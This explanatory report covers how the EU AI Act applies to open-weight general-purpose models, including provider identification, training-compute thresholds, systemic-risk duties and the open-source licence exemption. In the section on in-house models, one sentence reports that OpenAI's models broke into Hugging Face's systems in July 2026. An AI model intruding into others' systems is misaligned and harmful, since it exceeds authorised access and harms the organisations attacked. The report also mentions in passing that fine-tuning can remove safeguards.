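# Open-weight AI models and developer responsibility under the EU AI Act

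## Open-weight models and what the AI Act asks of developers

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 August 2024, applies both to these models and to models that people can reach only through a company's website or app. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on organisations that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into many products. The developer of one of the most capable models must assess and reduce its dangers, whether it keeps the model on its own servers or releases the parameters to the public. A developer that releases the parameters, however, gives up most of its control over what people do with the model.

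### What a developer gives away with the weights

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Training sets the weights by running the model on enormous amounts of text or images and adjusting the numbers until the output improves. This takes a great deal of hardware and money, but the result is a set of files that anyone who has them can copy at almost no cost. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) treat access to the weights as the part of openness that matters most for governance, because anyone with the weights can adapt the model to new purposes.

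People usually modify an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical letters so that it drafts better ones. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, the measures that keep a model from giving harmful help. Developers train some safeguards into the weights, so that the model refuses certain requests, and add others as separate software that screens what users ask and what the model answers. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the screening software, and Özcan and colleagues note that fine-tuning can alter the model's behaviour at minimal cost. They also cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by accident, a change that standard evaluations often miss.

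When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer processes every request. It can keep records, look for patterns of abuse and close the account of someone who keeps asking for help with malware. If testers find a fault, it can quickly install a corrected version for every user at once, or switch the model off if the fault is serious enough. When a copy runs on somebody else's machine, the developer cannot see the requests and has no account to close. It can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it, and deleting the files from Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. Many developers offer the same model both ways, but they can monitor, correct or switch off only the hosted copy.

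Users of open weights value the same independence. A researcher can test a downloaded model without an account, repeat the test a year later on the same version, and examine the weights. A company can run the model on confidential data without sending it to the developer.

Open-weight is a narrower term than open-source. In software, open-source means that the code is public and that the licence lets anyone use, change and share it. For an AI model, the equivalent would also include the training code and data, since nobody can rebuild a model from its weights alone. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, has published a definition for AI that requires much more than weights, and many releases that their developers call "open" fall short of it. Some also carry licences that forbid particular uses, although such terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and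 colleagues, for example, point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

### Product law and the two tiers of duties

Nathalie Smuha, a law professor at KU Leuven, calls the Act "a product safety legislation at heart" in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. She means that the EU regulates AI systems much as it does toys or medical devices, with one set of European requirements that grow stricter as the risk rises. The main duties fall on the provider. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025), a guide for Linux Foundation Europe, quotes the legal definition of a provider. The term covers any person or organisation that builds a model, or commissions one, and then places it on the market as its own, even if it charges nothing. Placing a model on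 the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. According to the European Commission, this can be done through downloads, cloud services or APIs, the connections through which other software calls a hosted model. The rules apply whether or not the provider is based in Europe.

This suits open weights better than one might expect, because a toymaker does not control a toy after the sale either, and product law largely holds the maker to the toy's condition when it left the factory. The comparison is weaker after release. A toymaker can recall a faulty batch, but an open-weight model stays in circulation even after its developer withdraws it. And while a child who takes a toy apart changes only that toy, someone who removes a model's safeguards can post the altered version for anyone to download.

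Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished applications such as a tool for sorting job applicants. General-purpose models have their own chapter, with two tiers of duties. The first tier, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, covers every general-purpose model. The second, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces in full, adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most powerful capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or its possible effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

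| Tier | What the provider must do | Relief for open-source release |
|---|---|---|
| Every general-purpose model (Article 53) | Keep technical documentation for the authorities; inform companies that build on the model; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content | From the two documentation duties only |
| Systemic-risk models, in addition (Article 55) | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack | None, and the first-tier relief also falls away |

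The division makes sense because open-weight models vary so widely in size. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face in mid-2025 were about 400 times larger than others. Only a few models come near the upper tier, but some of those are open. Osborne cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 25 models above the compute threshold in February 2025, including Mistral Large 2, whose weights the French company Mistral had published.

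Before release, a developer of open weights can do part of the second-tier work as a closed competitor would, by attacking the model, measuring it and recording the results. Other duties depend on having some continuing view of the model after release. Risk assessment under Article 55 also covers dangers that stem from the model's use, and a developer can report only the incidents it hears about. The European Commission explains the cybersecurity duty partly as a means to prevent theft, but anyone can download open weights without stealing them.

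EU lawmakers have acknowledged the difference elsewhere. In July 2026 they amended the Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent, where the provider intends that output or fails to take reasonable precautions against it. A recital in the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), singles out providers "retaining effective control", for instance through a web interface, as able to follow and report misuse. When users get round the precautions, the corrective steps must be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and the recital gives open-source releases as its example. This wording applies only to finished systems under that one prohibition, and Article 55 has nothing comparable for models.

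### How the rules arose in 2023

The Commission's April 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Smuha attributes their later addition to the rapid spread of generative AI, especially after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Members of the European Parliament then wrote duties for "foundation models", the usual term at the time. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) quotes their definition of a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality and adaptable to many distinct tasks. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as the lawyers' network GALA (2023) recorded.

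Parliament's text contained an open-source exemption, but Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* pointed out that it did not apply to foundation models. A new Article 28b bound providers of these models even when they released them under a free licence. Creative Commons' *European Parliament Gives Green Light to AI Act* (2023) argued that developing free software together and merely placing it in a public repository should not bring a developer under the Act. Creative Commons did share the concern about harmful downstream uses, and considered it particularly important that people who build on a model have enough information about it.

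In the autumn, the Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments, were negotiating a scheme with stricter rules for more powerful models when Germany, France and Italy turned against it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the reversal to pressure from those countries' AI companies and thought it could endanger the entire Act. Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report, quotes the three governments' joint paper, in which they insisted that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and its limits, and would initially face no sanctions. The cards would also cover intended uses and the results of bias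 studies, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*.

The governments' position has merit, particularly for open-weight models. Whoever applies a downloaded model decides what it does, so a rule about applications puts the duty on the party with control. But that party may be anonymous, outside Europe, or one of many thousands, whereas the developer is easy to find and is the only one who could have tested the model before its release.

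The Commission responded with a compromise text that, according to Taylor Wessing, kept the tiers but weakened the rules. Negotiators reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023. According to European Sources Online, Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Act was published in the Official Journal on 12 July.

The final text of the AI Act is a compromise on open source. *Recital 104*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers exceptions from the transparency requirements if the model's licence is free and its weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless the model presents a systemic risk. The European Commission justifies these exceptions by the value of open models for research and innovation and by the transparency that openness already provides. This reasoning also explains why the exceptions exclude models with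 systemic risk, since published weights can replace some of the documentation about a model but not an assessment of its dangers.

### The Code of Practice, the guidelines and the timetable

Articles 53 and 55 are short and give little detail. The requirement for "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", for example, is not specific enough for an engineer to know what to build. Two longer documents, neither of which is law, supply the detail.

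The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, is a voluntary set of measures. A provider that adheres to it may use it to demonstrate compliance with either article until a harmonised standard, a technical standard drawn up at the Commission's request, becomes available. Meeting the standard will give a provider a presumption of conformity for whatever the standard covers, but the articles attach no such presumption to the Code. A provider that declines to sign the Code has the same duties and must satisfy the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means of compliance". According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code accounts for the difficulty of monitoring open-weight models after release by relying instead on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model.

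The other document, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), came out on 18 July 2025. In it, the Commission interprets the Act's key terms, including those that determine who counts as a provider and which models qualify for the open-source exemption. The Commission says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission also says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A developer may disagree with them but should expect to defend its reading, possibly in court.

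The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For that year, it promised to treat signatories who had not yet carried out every commitment in the Code as acting in good faith. Its enforcement powers include requests for information, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and the withdrawal or recall of a model, although it describes technical dialogues with providers as its first tool of choice. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but *EU AI Act News* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives the 2026 and 2027 dates for models unchanged.

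The last of these dates is odd for open-weight models, because a company that published a systemic-risk model in June 2025 will not have to comply until other people have been copying and altering the files for more than two years.

### Control and permission

The difficulty is clearest with the power to recall a model. A developer can recall a hosted model by switching it off. Once a model has been downloaded, the developer can take down its own page and ask others to delete their copies, but it cannot check whether they did. It can still evaluate and document the model, so the duties still matter. But they were written for a provider that can still act on its product, and it is uncertain how much of the second tier still works when the provider cannot.

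Under Article 55, the provider evaluates its own model and reports serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises providers. Articles 53 and 55 both require authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential. Article 53 requires the provider to publish only a summary of training content, and Article 55 does not require it to publish anything. Neither article gives an outside researcher who doubts a company's assessment a right to see it or to test the model. With open weights, the researcher can at least test the model itself without permission. But if the duties make companies more reluctant to publish weights, researchers may depend more on developers' permission to test models, just as developers' own assessments gain legal importance.

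## Working out who is the provider and whether the model carries systemic risk

Most of a developer's obligations under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models depend on who placed the model on the EU market and how much computation was used to train it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the tests for both. Open-weight developers have a particular reason to apply these tests before release, because they cannot take back the copies afterwards.

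### The developer, the host and the consortium

In an example from the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that trains a model and uploads it to a repository is the provider, rather than the company that runs the repository. Hugging Face is therefore not the provider of models that others upload in the ordinary way. In another example, a company that pays a contractor to build a model and then places it on the market is the provider, rather than the contractor. In both cases, the provider is whoever releases the model as its own.

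A host rarely knows how a developer trained or tested a model, so it makes sense that the host has none of the provider's duties. But once the weights are public, the host may be the party best placed to notice altered copies and take them down.

An upload to a public hub counts as placing a model on the market only if the supply takes place "in the course of a commercial activity". A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its hosting service would presumably meet this condition, while a student who posts an experiment probably would not. It is less clear whether a university laboratory with industrial partners would.

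The provider is harder to identify when several organisations build a model together. The European Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, but depending on the case it may choose the consortium itself. A small non-profit that coordinates hundreds of volunteers could therefore be responsible for work by people it does not employ. Members would benefit from agreeing who the provider is before training starts, because the provider of a very large model may have to notify the Commission by then.

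A developer that also runs a chatbot built on its open weights has separate duties for the chatbot as an AI system. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that the boundary between model and system is so ambiguous that it is hard to tell which party has which obligation. They propose defining a model as trained parameters and an architecture, and a system as a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. This definition fits open-weight releases well, since the files in the repository are the model and the screening software on the developer's own servers is part of the system.

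### Models kept out of the EU or inside the laboratory

A developer outside Europe can fall under the Act even if all its customers are elsewhere. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a Canadian company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Germany. In the European Commission's view, the model reaches the EU market with the app, and the American developer is its provider. The developer avoids this only if it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' systems. If it has done so, the Canadian company becomes the provider of the model.

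Under this rule, a small company that downloads an open-weight model whose terms exclude Europe and builds it into a European product could take on the provider's duties for a model it did not train. If the model is in the upper tier, the company would have to assess its systemic risks without the original training records. The Commission does not explain whether a licence clause excluding Europe is clear enough when the download page remains open to European visitors.

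The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A laboratory can therefore train, test and discard experimental models without becoming a provider. The exclusion ends when the laboratory places a model on the market, so it cannot keep the exclusion by calling a public upload a research release.

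Keeping a model in-house does not always preserve the exclusion either. The Commission's examples of placing on the market include using a model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI's technical report found that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role. After the incident, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warned companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

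An open-weight developer could face a similar question if it uses a large unreleased model to generate training data for a smaller model it plans to publish. The developer could argue that the large model is a research tool. The Commission could reply that the developer needed the large model to make its product.

### Responsibility inside the provider

A company can be the provider even if no one in it has clear authority over the model's risks. Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice addresses this for systemic-risk models. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which the EU Publications Office dates to 28 October 2026, interprets the commitment and recommends how to carry it out.

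Measure 8.1 requires a provider to define and allocate four responsibilities: supervising how it assesses and reduces risk (risk oversight), managing the risks themselves (risk ownership), having other staff support and monitor that work, and checking whether the work is adequate (risk assurance). The provider must describe the allocation in its Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out how it manages systemic risk. Measure 8.2 requires it to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a healthy risk culture.

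The study concentrates on Measure 8.1 because it most needs clarification. It interprets the measure as courts interpret EU law, by its wording, context and purpose, and compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It also offers companies implementation priorities and a detailed checklist.

For an open-weight model, this allocation matters most just before release. The person who owns the risk needs the authority to stop the upload, and the people responsible for assurance have to finish their checks before it happens. A consortium also has to work out how to divide the four responsibilities among organisations that may be managed separately.

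### Estimating training compute

The next step after identifying the provider is to work out whether the model is general-purpose. The European Commission considered a precise list of tasks unworkable and chose a test based mainly on training compute, which is the total number of floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. A model is probably general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

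The test is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and a model below 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it has unusually wide abilities. The Commission chose 10^23 because it is typical of models with about a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. It had proposed a different value in its 2025 consultation, when its reference examples included several smaller models. It later dropped those examples because academic groups and research non-profits had trained the models purely for research.

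For a large dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is training compute, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, which are the words and word fragments that software splits text into. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working back through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

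Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25.

Many open-weight models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the model. The Commission offers the formula above only for dense models. For other designs, its general method is to multiply the number of passes through the model by the number of operations in each pass, so parameters that are not used for a token add almost nothing. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the estimate is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the systemic-risk threshold. Using the total parameter count would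 give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Thresholds exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission's "Model A" | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | None |
| The Commission's "Model C" | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
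| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^23 and 10^25 |

The Commission's two unnamed examples show how much the amount of training data matters. Model C has less than a sixth of Model A's parameters, but it exceeds the general-purpose threshold and Model A does not, because Model C's developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens.

An outsider who knows only a model's parameter count can calculate how many training tokens would bring it to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from 2026, uses 49 billion parameters per token, it would reach the threshold at about 34 trillion tokens. That is realistic, since the Commission's examples include two small models trained on 36 trillion tokens. With that many, the estimate for Mistral Large 4 would be 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold.

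A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission rates Nvidia's H100 chip at 989 trillion operations a second, so 10,000 of them at 50% utilisation would reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days. Whichever method it uses, the developer must believe its estimate is accurate within 30% and document its assumptions. A model estimated at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore be above the threshold.

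### What the total includes

The European Commission generally expects providers to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities towards the systemic-risk threshold, including any fine-tuning they do after the main training run. If a provider generates its own training data and does not publish it, the computation used to generate the data also counts. A provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten has to count the computation for all 100. If it builds a model by merging existing ones, it has to include the computation that went into each of them.

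The total excludes computation used for safety evaluations, so thorough testing cannot push a model over the threshold. It also excludes failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model, a larger model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one in a process called distillation. A developer could use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a parent model, keep it private, and publish a distilled model with a much smaller total. That total would include the computation used to generate any unpublished training data, but not the much larger amount used to train the parent.

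In the Commission's view, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, and everything the provider does to it afterwards is part of the same model. The compute used for the provider's updates therefore adds to the original total, and could take an open-weight model past 10^25 FLOP after people have downloaded early versions. Under a separate rule, anyone else who modifies the model becomes a provider if they use more than a third of the original training compute.

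### Which open-weight models are above the line

By this estimate, Llama 3.1 405B is well above the threshold. Epoch AI's February 2025 count also put Mistral Large 2 above it. Both models came out in 2024, so their providers have until August 2027 to comply.

For newer models, working out the tier depends on what the developer discloses. The published weights reveal the number of parameters, but not the number of training tokens or how much computation went into fine-tuning or synthetic data. The provider of a systemic-risk model must report its compute to the Commission, which keeps business secrets confidential. A researcher who has downloaded a model may therefore not know whether it is in the systemic-risk tier.

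It is also unclear whether the Commission revised its guidelines in 2026. Mayer Brown's bulletin of 30 July 2026 gave two dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, 18 July 2026 and 28 April 2026, but described the same 10^23 threshold and open-source exemption as the 2025 text. On 1 May 2026, the Commission's page for the guidelines still gave 18 July 2025 as the publication date and listed no revision. Mayer Brown's July date is probably an error for 18 July 2025, since the day and month match.

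The April date may refer to something else. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes frequently asked questions from the AI Office about compute thresholds, modified models and open-source releases. The page has no date, but its account of enforcement suggests that the AI Office issued the questions in 2026, before August. If so, the Commission added explanations without changing the thresholds.

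### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that its model will meet it. Large training runs need months of planning and a reserved supply of chips, so the Commission expects providers to estimate their training compute before the main run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start then. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it.

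This timing is hard to reconcile with the research exclusion. A planned model has not reached the market, and the Act excludes models under development from its definition of a general-purpose model. The Commission seems to resolve the conflict by looking at the developer's intention, since it expects notice from those who train a model "with a view to placing it on the market". A laboratory that has not yet decided whether to publish could reasonably argue that it has no duty to notify yet. Notifying would still be safer, because the Commission can designate a model as carrying systemic risk if its provider failed to notify, and can fine the provider.

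With its notification, a provider may argue that its model should not be classified as carrying systemic risk despite its compute, but it bears the burden of proof. The most direct argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The provider should support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts if training is unfinished. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the compute threshold.

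The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time, so this argument should become easier to make as those models improve. It is stronger for a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 than for one trained with the same amount in 2023. The provider of an open-weight model that is good but well behind the leading ones might succeed with it.

A provider cannot show that its model poses no systemic risk by promising safeguards. The Commission explains in paragraph 40 of the guidelines that a model with high-impact capabilities still poses systemic risks when its provider has reduced them or plans to, and that the provider must continue to assess and mitigate them. Safeguards count towards that duty.

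Ignoring safeguards when classifying models may seem unfair to a developer that has invested heavily in safety, but counting them would cause more trouble for open weights. A company with a hosted model could leave the upper tier by pointing to its filters and account checks, while a competitor that published an equally capable model could not, because users can run the weights without the filters. Under paragraph 40, both models are in the same class, and the difference in safeguards matters only when each company has to show that its own work.

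It is harder to say whether removing dangerous material from the training data counts as a safeguard or as a limit on the model's capabilities. A developer might leave out texts on virology so that the model never learns the subject. The Commission lists data curation among the information that may bear on a model's capabilities, so the developer could argue that the model lacks a capability. But the legal test compares the model's general capabilities with those of the most advanced models. A model that leads in programming and mathematics would probably still be classified as carrying systemic risk even if its training data contained nothing about viruses.

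The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission rejects them, it confirms that the duties applied from the moment the model met the threshold. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider, who must notify it again if the facts change substantially. A provider that hosts its model can keep it online while waiting for the decision and adjust afterwards. An open-weight developer counting on a favourable decision has good reason to wait for it before uploading the weights.

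### Capable models below the threshold

The main objection to the compute threshold is that it measures the compute used to train a model rather than what the model can do. For example, DeepSeek claimed at DeepSeek-V3's release that the model performed comparably to leading closed models, yet by the estimate above, training it took only a third of the threshold. Better training methods produce more capability from the same number of operations, and distillation passes on some of a larger model's ability without the compute used to train that larger model counting toward the total. Some models also improve when they have more time to compute an answer, which training compute does not measure.

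The European Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but defends using it because it is a single number that a developer can estimate before training, whereas benchmarks can only be run once a model exists. An early estimate is a considerable advantage for developers of open-weight models, because they learn their duties while they can still decide not to publish.

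The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The provider's extra duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons.

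Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for systemic risk, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the model's reach. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy and its use of tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, can be decisive. Other people often supply the tools for an open-weight model after its release, so the Commission would have to judge the model partly by what they are likely to connect to it.

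Reach is also difficult to measure for an open model. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The annex also refers to the number of registered end-users. But companies that download weights do not have to register with the developer. Repositories can count downloads, but one download may serve an entire company and one engineer may download the same files repeatedly, so a popular open model could exceed 10,000 business users without anyone being able to prove it.

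Designation therefore answers the objection well for hosted models but less well for open-weight ones. A developer that expects to stay below 10^25 has no duty to notify, so the Commission may first hear of a capable open model when it is published. The AI Office encourages developers to cooperate informally during training, which could give it earlier warning, but this is voluntary. The Commission can also lower the threshold or add benchmarks to it. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 would have covered DeepSeek-V3, but also weaker models that used as much compute. Without such a change, the Commission will often be able to designate an open model only after its weights are public.

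## Checking whether the open-source exemption applies

A developer whose general-purpose model falls below the systemic-risk tier can reduce its duties by choosing how it publishes the weights. Article 53(2) of the AI Act exempts providers of freely licensed models from two documentation duties, and Article 54(6) exempts those outside the EU from appointing a representative there. To qualify, a provider must meet conditions on the licence, on how it makes money from the model and on what it publishes alongside the weights, so labelling the model "open source" is not enough.

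### Separate exemptions for systems and models

The Act also has an exemption for finished applications, which developers can easily confuse with the one for models. Article 2(12), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems with free and open-source licences from the whole Act unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. Article 5 bans certain practices, and Article 50 requires transparency. For example, chatbot providers must let people know they are talking to a machine.

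The Act puts few duties on other systems, so this exemption removes little. For an open-source spam filter, it mainly removes the Article 4 duty on companies to support their staff's understanding of AI. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, calls the exclusion "largely formal" because the copyright policy and the training summary are still compulsory. Those duties apply to providers of general-purpose models, not systems, but the description also fits the exemption for systems.

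An open-source image generator benefits even less from the exemption. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), the new bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images apply from 2 December 2026. From the same date, generative systems already on the market must mark their output in machine-readable form. The law firm thinks a provider relying on contractual terms alone would struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate, so an open-licence clause prohibiting such images will probably not be enough.

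The exemption in Article 2(12) applies to AI systems, not models, so a developer that publishes weights together with an open-source chat program has to check the program against Article 2(12) and the weights against Article 53(2).

Osborne lists a further exemption, in Article 25(4). A company that builds a high-risk system must agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement, but the text in the Official Journal of the European Union excludes general-purpose models from the exemption. Read literally, the Act could free a developer from documenting its model for builders under Article 53 but still require it to sign a written agreement with one of them. It is hard to see how a developer could sign an agreement with someone who downloads its model anonymously, and the developer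 could argue that it does not "supply" everyone who takes a file from a public page. This will start to matter in practice in December 2027, when the first rules for high-risk systems apply.

### What the model exemption lifts and what it leaves

The larger of the two documentation duties is to keep a technical file that the AI Office and national authorities can ask to see. The file covers how the provider trained and tested the model, what its evaluations found, and, under Annex XI of the Act, the training compute and energy consumption. The other duty is to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own obligations.

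The exemption from appointing a representative helps only developers based outside the EU. The AI Office may contact the representative instead of the provider, according to *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*, a copy of the provision. A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must end the arrangement and inform the AI Office. A small laboratory in Canada or India may benefit more from not paying for a representative than from the reduced paperwork. But the AI Office then has nobody in the EU to contact about the laboratory's remaining duties.

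A provider that qualifies for the exemption still needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting notices from rights holders who refuse to have their works mined for data. It must also publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template. The European Commission explains in its guidelines that a free licence does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law. Article 53(3) also requires the provider to cooperate with the authorities.

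### The rights that the licence must grant

The licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. Recital 102 describes the same freedoms. It is not binding, but Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) treats it as a sign of what the legislators intended. In the European Commission's view, a licence that withholds any of these rights does not qualify for the exemption.

Anyone must be able to obtain the model for free, and the provider must not use its intellectual property rights to restrict what people do with it. People must also be free to modify the model and distribute the result. The provider may require credit and redistribution under the same or comparable terms, which the text in DATUREX's *Recital 102* also allows. If the provider does not require such terms, people can sell their modified versions under closed licences.

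Apache 2.0 and the MIT licence easily meet the exemption's licence condition. Both are standard software licences that permit any use, including commercial use, as long as anyone who redistributes the material keeps the copyright notice and the licence text.

The licence for Meta's Llama models does not meet the exemption's licence condition, even though it lets most companies use the models commercially for free. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask Meta for a separate licence. Only a handful of companies are that large, but the Commission gives user-scale thresholds as an example of a disqualifying term, regardless of how many companies they affect.

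Llama 3.1 405B would not be exempt under any licence, because it is above the systemic-risk threshold. The 70-billion-parameter version was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which puts its estimated training compute at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the threshold, so a qualifying licence would have exempted Meta from the two documentation duties for this model.

Research-only licences do not meet the exemption's licence requirement either. Mistral released Mistral Large 2 under one and sold separate licences to companies that wanted to run the model commercially. Those sales count as monetisation, which is a second reason the exemption does not apply.

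| Licence | Main condition | Can a model below the systemic-risk tier qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 or MIT | Keep the copyright notice and licence text | Yes |
| Llama licence | Separate permission for companies with over 700 million monthly users | No |
| Research-only licence | No commercial use | No |
| Free licence with safety restrictions | No use for listed harmful purposes | Possibly, if the restrictions are proportionate |

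Meta has since used a licence that qualifies. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. A dense model of that size would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach the systemic-risk threshold. But Meta derived Glimmer from an earlier model, Muse Spark, and some of that model's compute might also count towards the threshold, depending on how Meta derived it. TechCentral.ie says Meta's approach fits the exemption in Article 53, but that does not show Meta chose the licence for that reason.

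### Safety restrictions and user verification

The Commission's guidelines appear inconsistent about restrictions meant to prevent harm. Paragraph 80 allows no limits on use except those that ensure credit and comparable terms of distribution. But paragraph 84 lets a licensor forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. Paragraph 84 is best read as an exception to paragraph 80, although the Commission does not say so.

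The Responsible AI Licenses that accompany BLOOM, a language model from a large research collaboration, and early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion already list forbidden uses. A clause against designing biological weapons would probably satisfy paragraph 84, but a clause against training competing models would not, since it protects the licensor's business rather than the public. BLOOM's licence also forbids using the model to give medical advice. That clause is harder to judge, because a hospital could use the model this way under careful supervision.

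The Open Source Initiative's standard definition of open-source software would not allow any of these clauses, because it forbids licences from discriminating against any field of activity, however dangerous. The Commission is therefore willing to treat some licences as free and open-source that the Initiative would reject. This is reasonable for a safety law, since otherwise a developer would lose the exemption by forbidding the worst uses of its model. But a licence that satisfies the Commission may not satisfy the open-source community, and one that satisfies the community may not satisfy the Commission.

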